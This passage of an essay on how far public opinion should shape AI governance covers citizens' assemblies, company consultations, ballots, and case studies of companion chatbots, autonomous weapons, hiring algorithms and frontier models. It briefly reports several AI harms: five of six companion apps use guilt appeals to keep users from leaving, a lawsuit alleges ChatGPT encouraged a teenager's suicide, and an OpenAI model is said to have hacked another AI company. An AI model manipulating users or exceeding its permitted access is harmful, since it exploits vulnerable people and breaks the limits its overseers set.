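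The organisers had foreseen this problem, so they also recruited 77 people who had not been active on the issue, who met, spent two weeks learning about GM crops, and met again. At first they were less decided than the people who had volunteered for the open debate. As they learned more, they became more worried but also saw more possible benefits. The open debate therefore exaggerated how many people were firmly opposed, but the unease was real. In 2004 the government rejected a general ban on GM crops and approved one variety of GM maize, with conditions. Its developer then gave up on growing it in Britain.

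In 2026, California invited all residents to contribute ideas about AI and work through its Engaged California programme, and planned to follow this with live discussions among a smaller group that reflected the state's workforce (Governor of California, *Governor Newsom launches Engaged California statewide for the first time*, 2026). This order makes sense because an open call can turn up objections the organisers had not thought of, which a more representative group can then weigh. *Newsom Releases First-in-the-Nation Report on Californians' AI Priorities* (2026) lists making AI companies answer for the harm they cause among the most strongly supported themes. The state says the recommendations will help guide policy, which does not commit it to following them.

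### Companies that consult the public

In 2023 Anthropic and the Collective Intelligence Project, a non-profit, asked about 1,000 Americans what rules a chatbot should follow. Participants in this exercise, *Collective Constitutional AI*, voted on each other's suggestions using software called Polis, which groups people who vote alike. To choose among the suggestions, the researchers scored each one by multiplying together the shares of people in each group who agreed with it.

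Suppose 70% of participants fall into one group and 30% into another. If 95% of the larger group and 30% of the smaller group agree with a rule, it has 75.5% support overall but scores 0.95 × 0.30 = 0.29. A rule that 65% of each group supports scores 0.65 × 0.65 = 0.42 and ranks higher. Multiplying the groups' levels of support stops a large group from outvoting a small one, but it also tends to drop the questions on which people disagree most, including many objections of principle.

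The public's rules overlapped with Anthropic's by about half, and emphasized objectivity and making the chatbot accessible more. The researchers trained one model on each set of rules. The model trained on the public's rules showed less bias than the other on a test of social stereotypes and did about as well in language and mathematics. This was an experiment, but Anthropic later credited it for a principle about disabled people that the company added to the rules for its commercial Claude models.

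In 2023 OpenAI paid ten outside teams to try out forms of public input. Konya, Schirch and colleagues (2023), in *Democratic Policy Development using Collective Dialogues and AI*, used GPT-4 to turn points of agreement among Americans into draft policies for chatbots, which experts and the public then revised. They tested the process on medical advice, vaccine information and wars, and at least 70% of every major demographic group supported the resulting policies. In 2025 OpenAI asked about 1,000 people in various countries to judge chatbot answers and compared their judgments with its Model Spec, the document that describes how its models should behave. The company changed some passages, postponed other changes and rejected a few. A change to the document affects users only once OpenAI trains its models to follow it.

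Consultation has changed some of the rules for AI models, but the companies chose the questions and decided which changes to accept. Meta was one of six companies behind the 2025 discussions of AI agents, and its *2025 Industry-Wide Forum on AI Agents* (2026) gives the guiding questions as how people should use agents and where users see the most value in them. Neither question leaves much room for the view that companies shouldn't release agents yet. Outside organisations checked the briefing for balance, but that couldn't make up for the omission. Meta lists what participants wanted but doesn't mention changing any product as a result. Tech Policy Press' *Public participation is essential to decide the future of AI* recommends that public research bodies pay for assemblies on AI, to keep them independent of the industry.

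If the housing program's vendor has consulted tenants, the city can use their comments on the screens and the wording of letters. The city should ask tenants separately whether they want the program at all.

### Ballots

A vote can bind a government, which polls and citizens' assemblies usually don't. On 3 November 2026, American voters favoured limits on data centres, which house the computers AI runs on, in 40 of 41 local contests. Bonatesta (2026), in *Voters favored limiting data center development*, counts five complete bans and twelve partial ones among the measures that passed. Voters also rejected cameras that read licence plates automatically, according to Reason's *Midterms 2026* (2026).

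A town is more likely to hold such a vote when a developer has plans there and opponents have organised, so the 40 out of 41 result does not mean that 98% of American towns would vote the same way. The result also doesn't show why people voted as they did. One person may have voted for a ban because of the noise and another because she thinks AI is wrong, and quieter fans would satisfy only the first.

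A vote is a bad way to settle whether the housing program makes more mistakes than a judge, but it makes more sense for an objection of principle that people have already argued over at length. A city can also combine methods, as Ireland did with its near-total ban on abortion. An assembly of 99 citizens spent months on the ban and recommended ending it, and in 2018 two-thirds of voters agreed in a referendum.

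### Should the public have authority at all?

The main argument for giving the public real power is that people should consent to the risks they bear. The University of Edinburgh's *Citizens’ assembly key to giving public a voice on AI* reports that in a 2025 survey, 60% of British adults felt they had no meaningful input into government decisions about AI. It also reports that 99 participants from government, industry, universities and the wider public recommended a permanent citizens' assembly on AI.

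Forty people drawn by lot can't consent on behalf of a million others who never chose them. Supporters of deliberation reply that a decision's legitimacy comes from the quality of the reasoning behind it, not from adding up preferences (Carnegie Endowment, 2026). That is a good reason to take an assembly's advice seriously, but a tenant who loses her case may not care how well 40 strangers argued. Many people might accept the outcome anyway. Lukensmeyer (2026), in *Democracy in Practice*, studied three American exercises and found people willing to accept such bodies' decisions, though she raises concerns about whether they are representative and accountable.

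The other argument is that the public knows things that specialists don't. Data & Society's *Algorithmic Impact Assessment Toolkit* (2026) advises governments to talk to the people a system will affect before adopting it, because this can expose false assumptions in the design. A tenant may know, for example, that her neighbours report broken boilers by phone and so have no written record to upload. This supports listening to tenants but doesn't show that they should have the final say.

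Opponents point out that most people know little about AI. Deliberation helps, but four days of hearings won't teach anyone to estimate a failure rate, so the city shouldn't ask an assembly to do it. Opponents also worry that whoever frames the question controls the answer. The companies' choice of questions shows that this danger is real, but a vendor's safety report has the same weakness, and fewer people usually scrutinize it.

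Majorities can also impose their choices on minorities. The three uses of AI in Arnesen's experiment affect refugees, prisoners and people on welfare. A random sample of the population contains few of them, so most of the people who became more supportive were probably thinking about a system that would never judge them. In the housing case, home-owners could outvote tenants. The city could reserve half the seats in its assembly for tenants and small landlords. It should also exempt some protections, such as the right to appeal to a judge, from any vote.

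The philosopher Johannes Himmelreich raises broader doubts in *Against "Democratizing AI"* (2023). He argues that much of AI needs no special democratic approval because it doesn't exercise the kind of power that calls for it. He says extra participation duplicates the work of the legislatures, regulators and courts that already govern AI. It also takes a lot of time, which is unjust because some people have more time to spare than others. He adds that the public can overlook moral problems, and he doubts that wide participation is feasible. He would rather democratize the agencies that already make these decisions.

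His argument is convincing against holding an assembly on every photo filter, but less so for the housing court, which can evict a family. The Swiss volunteers' education supports his worry about time, though the lottery corrected that imbalance, and a city can pay participants and provide childcare. His point about existing institutions is the hardest to answer. If the city council already holds open hearings and tenants can vote out its members, an assembly may add little. It adds more where a procurement office would otherwise buy the program without public discussion.

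### Who should decide what

Xiyue proposes that citizens set values and acceptable risk while specialists diagnose technical failures, and applies the same split to emergencies and their aftermath. Officials would respond to emergencies within limits that citizens had helped to set, and an assembly would later judge whether they had acted properly. Specialists would still handle diagnosis because it takes speed and expertise, and because sharing the details with an assembly could be dangerous.

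Some of this would work well for the housing court. An assembly could decide beforehand that the court must suspend the program if tenants without lawyers start to do much worse than they did when judges heard their cases. The court could then act without first having to call 40 people together.

In *Let The People Set The Pace Of Frontier AI*, an essay written with Audrey Tang, Landemore (2026) proposes a much larger citizens' assembly, one that is worldwide and independent of both companies and governments. AI companies have promised outside evaluators close access to their systems, but these evaluators work by arrangement with the companies and judge them against limits the companies set. Landemore and Tang doubt that this will reassure a rival company, let alone a rival government. A worldwide assembly might be more credible, but it would still need governments willing to act on what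 it said.

The division doesn't work when citizens can't say what they want until specialists have shown them what is possible. Suppose the housing program also predicts which tenants won't keep up with a repayment plan, and the court refuses plans to the tenants the program flags. The figures below are invented.

| | Neighbourhood A | Neighbourhood B |
|---|---|---|
| Tenants | 100 | 100 |
| Would fail to repay | 50 | 20 |
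| Flagged, and would fail | 40 | 16 |
| Flagged, but would repay | 10 | 4 |

In both neighbourhoods, the program catches 80% of the tenants who would fail, and 80% of the tenants it flags would fail. A specialist could fairly call it equally accurate for both. But it wrongly flags 10 of the 50 reliable tenants in A (20%) and only 4 of the 80 in B (5%). A reliable tenant in A is therefore four times as likely as one in B to lose a repayment plan she would have kept to.

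As long as more tenants fail to repay in A, an imperfect program can't be equal on all three measures, so the city can't remove the difference without giving up equality on another measure. If an assembly asked only for "a fair program", the specialists would have to choose which unfairness to allow, and they might not notice that they had made a moral choice. But the assembly couldn't have made that choice on its first day either, because few members would have known that the measures conflict.

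The specialists and the assembly therefore need to meet more than once. The specialists can present several versions of the program, with the number of people each would wrong in each neighbourhood, and the assembly can choose one or reject them all. Members may also question the table, for instance by asking whether a tenant who missed a payment while in hospital "failed to repay". The answer changes both the error rate and who loses a home, though a specialist might consider it a detail of the data.

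The assembly will face a similar difficulty if the program fails, because it will have to judge the court's conduct from a diagnosis that the vendor's engineers or the court's own staff may have written. Whoever writes the diagnosis has to decide how sure to be before blaming the software, and that is partly a value judgement, as it is with any claim that a system is safe. The city could pay for the assembly to hire its own technical adviser, who can see the program's records and has never worked for the vendor.

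## Four AI deployments judged by these tests

The school cameras and the housing court are invented cases with convenient numbers. In real deployments, studies disagree and people raise several kinds of objection at once, and the same steps settle more in some cases than in others.

### Companion chatbots

Most people who dislike AI companions don't seem to think them dangerous. In the survey of 100 uses of AI, far more people called a romance with a robot unnatural than called it risky. In a Kinsey study cited by Gizmodo, 61% of adults counted sexting or a romantic connection with a chatbot as cheating, though only 24% said the same of flirting in a July 2026 Talker Research poll. In Verasight's *Few Americans would consider AI as a romantic partner* (2026), 88% of adults were "not likely at all" to consider a romantic relationship with AI. Still, 27% of American adults who use the internet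 talk to chatbots socially, according to the Imagining the Digital Future Center's *The Rise of AI Companions*, and 31% of those users considered their chatbot a friend.

The evidence of harm is mixed. *A Longitudinal Randomized Control Study of Companion Chatbot Use* (Guingrich and Graziano, 2025) randomly assigned 183 people to either chat with Replika, a popular companion app, or play word games for at least ten minutes a day for three weeks. Loneliness and relationships were much the same in both groups. Four weeks later, the word games had proved more habit-forming than Replika, according to a review, *AI Companions as Hyper Attachment and Caregiving Targets* (2026).

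Zhao, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *AI Deactivation Reduces Loneliness and Increases Social Interaction*, studied 625 active ChatGPT users in the United States who had agreed to give up AI assistants for $40 a week. One group abstained for two weeks and the other for a single day, with software blocking more than thirty assistants. The two-week group became less lonely than the one-day group, by about a tenth of a standard deviation, and met more people in person. Their mood and general well-being didn't measurably change. Two weeks after the trial, the gap in loneliness had grown to 0.16 standard deviations, but this figure is less reliable because 34% of the one-day group and 24% of the two-week group had stopped answering by then.

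These two trials conflict less than they appear to. Three weeks of Replika at ten minutes a day may be too little to change anyone's social life, and in the ChatGPT trial the people with the oldest accounts gained most from stopping. If the harm builds up over years, a short pilot with new users will not detect it.

The evidence on long-term use of companion apps is only correlational. For *Living with AI Companions* (2026), Zhang, Zhao and colleagues surveyed 1,182 users of Character.AI, an app for talking to invented characters, and surveyed 439 again about a year later. Users whose chatbot use was one standard deviation more intense spent 0.17 standard deviations less time with other people in person. Each standard deviation of time with people went with about 0.14 standard deviations more well-being. Multiplying the two gives a well-being loss of roughly 0.024 standard deviations, which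 is tiny. The team also measured chatbot use and time with people in the same follow-up survey, so some users may have lost friends first and turned to the chatbot afterwards. *CoMPASS* (2026) cites two studies in which chatbots reduced loneliness about as much as human contact did.

The public's revulsion mostly missed the harm that researchers found. The people in the ChatGPT trial used AI largely for work, and only 3.2% of the conversations that Zhao and colleagues collected were about relationships or personal reflection. Some of those who gave it up described asking friends or colleagues things they would otherwise have asked a chatbot. Hardly anyone finds such everyday use repellent. In *What Makes AI Applications Acceptable or Unacceptable?* (2025), planning social events with AI scored 5.67 out of 7 for acceptability and ordering groceries with it scored 5.74, compared with 1.89 for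 the robot romance.

The most serious reports concern minors. In February 2024 Sewell Setzer, a 14-year-old in Florida, killed himself after months of intense conversations with a Character.AI character, and his mother sued the company. In August 2025 the parents of Adam Raine, who was 16, sued OpenAI over his suicide, alleging that ChatGPT had encouraged him. Character.AI announced that autumn that it would bar under-18s from open-ended chats. Lawsuits can't show how often such cases occur, and a survey that Zhang and colleagues cite found that about three-quarters of American teenagers had tried an AI companion. But ChatGPT is a general assistant, so here too the danger isn't limited to products people find creepy.

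Some complaints about AI companions are much more informative than "it's unnatural". An audit described in *AI Companions as Hyper Attachment and Caregiving Targets* found that five of six major apps tried to stop users from leaving with tactics such as guilt appeals, which kept them talking longer. Most people have met someone who does this. A father who reports that his daughter's app pleads with her at bedtime is describing a real practice that a regulator can test for.

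The revulsion itself also harms users. A participant interviewed for *The Arc of Artificial Romance* (2026) thought the worst part of having an AI partner was that "you can't tell anyone". Another felt ashamed after watching videos that mocked people like her. Users who hide the relationship are harder to help if it goes wrong.

A regulator should therefore give disgust at artificial romance very little weight as evidence of harm, because people would feel it whether or not the apps made anyone lonelier. The audit and the reports about minors are good reasons for age limits and a ban on manipulative goodbyes, and both rules should cover general assistants too. Nothing found so far would justify keeping the apps from adults. Couples can decide for themselves whether using the apps counts as cheating.

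### Autonomous weapons

Autonomous weapons, which choose and attack targets by themselves once someone switches them on, are among the least popular uses of AI. *Algorithmic Discrimination Causes Less Moral Outrage than Human Discrimination*, by Bigman, Wilson and colleagues, reviews research in which people seem averse to machines making life-or-death decisions, including military ones, partly because machines can't feel emotions.

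In 2013 Christof Heyns, then a United Nations expert on unlawful killings, argued to the UN's Human Rights Council that machines should not, as a matter of principle, hold the power of life and death over people. A soldier can recognise a target as a human being and hold fire, whereas a machine only matches a pattern, which treats the victim as less than a person. One reply is that an artillery shell doesn't recognise anyone either, and that a soldier who kills out of hatred hardly respects his victim's dignity. Heyns's defenders can answer that a human being still decided to fire the shell. Landmines are a closer comparison, since nobody decides whom they kill, and most countries have banned the kind that targets people.

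It isn't clear how many people really hold this objection. The survey questions in *Beyond Killer Robots* couldn't separate it from a fear that the weapons will make mistakes. Ondřej Rosendorf, Michal Smetana and Marek Vranka tried to separate the two in an experiment with Americans. They found that attitudes depended heavily on whether people believed the weapons made more errors than human-operated ones, and only limited evidence that worries about dignity drove the opposition. If that is right, much of the opposition that looks principled is about harm, and evidence could change it.

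That evidence barely exists. The roboticist Ronald Arkin has argued that machines could obey the laws of war better than soldiers do, since a machine doesn't panic, want revenge or need to shoot first to save itself. One incident offers him some support. In 1988 the American warship *Vincennes* shot down an Iranian airliner, killing 290 people. The ship's computer had correctly recorded the plane as climbing, while members of the crew reported that it was descending. But in 2003, during the Iraq war, an American Patriot battery mistook a British jet for a missile and shot it down, killing two airmen. The battery's crew had very little time to question the machine before they fired.

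Nobody can estimate an error rate from two accidents. Armies have reasons to keep their failures secret, and a weapon that performs well on a test range may do much worse against an enemy who is trying to fool it. Members of the public can't guess the rate either, so their horror is almost no evidence of how accurate the weapons are.

Even a reliable death rate per strike would not show how many bystanders die in total, which also depends on the number of strikes. Suppose (the figures are invented) that a hundred strikes ordered by soldiers kill six bystanders, while a hundred strikes by an autonomous drone kill four. If the drones are so cheap that the army carries out two hundred strikes instead of one hundred, bystander deaths rise from six to eight. A defence ministry that is told the drone is a third safer should also ask how much more often it will be used.

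The objection of principle then needs a political decision, and it is hard to say who should make it, because voters in the country that buys the weapons won't live where they are used. In December 2024 the UN General Assembly backed further talks on autonomous weapons by 166 votes to 3, which shows widespread unease among governments. But the resolution isn't binding, and the Martens clause doesn't settle the matter either.

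The International Committee of the Red Cross proposed a reasonable compromise in 2021. It would prohibit autonomous weapons that target people and those whose effects nobody can adequately predict, and restrict the rest. Warships already carry guns that shoot down incoming missiles automatically, and hardly anyone finds these horrifying, so the proposal roughly follows the line people seem to draw. It treats the objection of principle as a fixed constraint in the cases where that objection is strongest. But if good evidence one day showed that weapons aimed at people spared many civilians, somebody would have to weigh those lives against the claim about dignity, and none of the methods for combining moral views can do that without an arbitrary choice of scale.

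### Hiring algorithms

Amazon developed a program to screen job applications and found that it marked women down, for example when a CV mentioned a women's chess club. The company scrapped the program and said it had never used it. Bigman and colleagues based eight studies on this case to find out whether people mind discrimination less when software does it.

In the second study, 770 Americans read about a technology company that hired almost no women because of the first stage of its screening. Half read that a self-learning algorithm had given women lower ratings, and half read that a human recruiter had. Everyone then rated their anger, outrage and disgust. The table shows the averages from this study and two others, on scales from 0 to 100.

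| What people rated | Algorithm | Person |
|---|---|---|
| Outrage at the discrimination (770 people) | 61 | 73 |
| Outrage at the company before hearing of any discrimination (458 people) | 24 | 11 |
| Outrage at the company afterwards (same people) | 65 | 60 |
| Company's liability for intentional discrimination (225 men) | 49 | 67 |

The first difference is 0.42 standard deviations. It wasn't statistically significant in the original sample of 240, but it was after the team recruited more people, as they had announced in advance they would. Five further experiments on race, age and sex discrimination found the same effect, with differences from 0.26 to 0.80. The smallest is probably the most accurate because it came from the largest and most representative sample, about 1,500 people in Britain.

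People seem calmer because they don't think software has a motive. When Bigman and colleagues told participants that a company with a record of treating women badly had written the algorithm, outrage rose to the same level as for a human recruiter. Ignorance doesn't explain the calm, because among 155 workers at Norwegian technology firms, those who claimed to know most about AI showed the largest gap between their reactions to a person and to an algorithm. This is worrying because they are best placed to notice a problem and raise it.

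The third study limits the finding. People disliked the company more from the start if it used an algorithm, and hearing about the discrimination added 41 points to their outrage, compared with 49 when the recruiter was human. They ended up about equally angry with both companies, and the gap of about four points was not significant. So a company can't count on avoiding all the blame by using software.

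Later research also finds weaker moral reactions to discrimination by AI than by people, but the findings differ on who is held responsible. Hu, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Moral deficiency in AI decision-making*, found this pattern in China for discrimination by education, age and sex. For age, the average reaction was 4.39 for AI and 5.30 for people. *Blaming Humans and Machines* (2023) found that participants didn't blame an AI system more when it gave a discriminatory reason for its decision, but blamed its developer and user more. Alon-Barkat, Busuioc and colleagues (2025), in *Algorithmic discrimination in public service provision*, found in an experiment with 2,483 people in the Netherlands that the public held government bodies just as responsible for discrimination by an algorithm as by an official. Participants held these bodies less responsible if an outside firm had developed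 the algorithm, which gives governments a reason to buy algorithms rather than develop them.

Rejected applicants may also keep quiet. *For Me or Against Me?* found that people reacted less negatively to an unfavourable decision about themselves when AI made it, because they thought AI was fairer.

All of these experiments probably understate the problem, because the researchers told participants that discrimination had occurred, while a real applicant sees only her own rejection. Suppose 1,000 men and 1,000 equally qualified women apply to an employer, and its software passes 300 men and 200 women to the next stage. Each of the 800 rejected women knows that many men failed too, and none of them can see the pattern. An auditor with the totals can quickly work out that women pass at 67% of the men's rate. American regulators treat anything below 80% as a warning sign.

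The lack of complaints to the employer is therefore very weak evidence that the software is fair, since applicants would complain nearly as rarely if it weren't. The board should order an audit whether or not anybody has complained. It should also audit the recruiters. In an American experiment that Bigman and colleagues cite, employers responded 50% more often to a CV with a white-sounding name than to an equivalent one with a Black-sounding name, which works out at the same 67%. Biased software may still be an improvement on recruiters, and it is usually easier to correct than a person.

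Since 2023, New York City has required employers that use automated hiring software to publish a yearly bias audit. Researchers who checked 391 employers soon after the law took effect found published audits at only 18. Some of the others may not have used the software, but the public had no way of knowing that, and there was no great outcry.

### The most powerful models

Many experts are warning the public about the most capable AI models, whereas with other new technologies experts often try to calm the public. In October 2025 the Future of Life Institute, a non-profit that campaigns on AI risk, published a statement calling for a ban on developing superintelligence, meaning AI that outperforms humans at essentially every mental task. The ban would last until there was broad scientific agreement that such AI could be built safely and strong public support for building it. Geoffrey Hinton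 and Yoshua Bengio, two of the most cited researchers in the field, signed it, along with politicians, clergy and celebrities.

The institute also polled 2,000 American adults, and 64% said that nobody should develop superhuman AI until it was proven safe and controllable, or that nobody should develop it at all. Only 5% favoured fast development with little regulation. A campaigning body paid for the poll, and the 64% combines two rather different views, but independent polling, such as AP-NORC's in September 2026, has produced broadly similar results.

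On 12 November 2026, four non-profits, including the consumer group Public Citizen, asked a court in San Francisco to stop Anthropic, Google, Meta, OpenAI and SpaceX's AI division from developing or deploying new models. The groups cite cyberattacks by AI systems and the companies' own admissions that the technology could one day destroy humanity, Swenson (2026) reports in *Advocacy groups sue AI giants to freeze new models*. According to Bot Mutiny's *Nonprofits Sue OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta to Freeze Frontier AI* (2026), the suit relies on California's law against unfair competition and lists five practices it calls unlawful, including the development of superintelligence. A judge may decide whether the companies broke that law without deciding how much risk is acceptable.

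The public's alarm adds little evidence of danger beyond the experts' alarm, because much of it comes from the experts. The lawsuit quotes the companies, and people read about the researchers' warnings in newspapers.

This happened in a small study, *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* (Kestin and Soares, 2026), which questioned 89 people before and after an evening event at Harvard University. At the event, Soares, who runs a research institute that wants AI development stopped, argued that superintelligence would kill everyone. The typical estimate of the chance of human extinction or permanent loss of power rose from about 50% to about 70%. Of the 15 people who had previously heard only a little about the subject, nine raised their estimates and none lowered them. Of the ten self-described experts, none raised their estimates and two lowered them. The audience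 had chosen to come, and Soares was both speaker and author, so the percentages are weak evidence of what other people think. Still, a newcomer's estimate given after a single talk adds little evidence beyond the speaker's own estimate.

Some of the public's worry does have independent roots. In the Associated Press's *64% of Americans think AI is moving too fast* (2026), a truck driver from Minnesota describes his fear of self-driving lorries running day and night on his own route. He knows that job better than most AI researchers do, though he also mentions the film *Terminator*, which lends his view less support. "Too fast" covers his fear for his living, other people's fear of extinction and many other worries, so the 64% in that poll can't all count as evidence about losing control of AI.

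The experts' alarm has to be judged on its own evidence, which includes incidents such as an OpenAI model hacking into another AI company in July 2026 and internal tests described to Axios by worried staff. Outsiders can't inspect most of those tests, and specialists such as Kapoor and colleagues expect slower change. Kestin and Soares cite a 2023 survey in which the median AI researcher put the chance of extinction or a similar disaster at 5%. The average was higher, at 16.2%, because a minority gave very high figures.

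Public opinion matters far more in deciding how much risk to accept, because everyone would bear the risk and hardly anyone has agreed to it. If the chance of disaster were 5%, developing the models would be worth it only if the disaster were less than 19 times as bad as the benefits were good, and few people would say that of human extinction. Under the October 2025 statement, scientists would judge whether the technology is safe and the public would decide whether it wants it, which is a sensible division.

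The steps can't establish whether a halt would work. Some risk would remain if five American companies stopped, because developers elsewhere, notably in China, may carry on. If the halt cut a 5% risk to 4%, that one-point reduction would have to be weighed against all the benefits it delayed. If it gave governments time to agree on common limits, it might reduce the risk much more. It could also increase the risk by giving a less careful developer the lead. A government can't learn which of these would happen from a poll or the 2023 survey, so the strong public wish for a slowdown is a good reason to seek one that other countries would join, but a weaker reason for five companies to stop alone.

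The table sets out where each of the four cases ends up.

| Deployment | Main objection | Is the reaction informative about harm? | What specialists find | Weight that follows |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Companion chatbots | Artificial romance is unnatural | Barely, since ordinary assistants also seem to increase loneliness | Small average effects, manipulative apps, grave cases among minors | Little for the disgust, a lot for specific complaints about children and manipulation |
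| Autonomous weapons | Machines should not decide to kill, mixed with fear of mistakes | No, because the public can't judge error rates | Arguments and accidents on both sides, no reliable rates | Enough to bar weapons that target people, unless strong evidence shows they save civilians, when there is no clear answer |
| Hiring algorithms | Discrimination, when people notice it | Silence means very little | Bias that an audit can measure, in software and in recruiters | Audit without waiting for complaints |
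| Most powerful models | Possible catastrophe that nobody agreed to risk | It adds little to the experts' own alarm | Serious disagreement about the size and speed of the danger | Heavy on how much risk to accept, light on how big the risk is |
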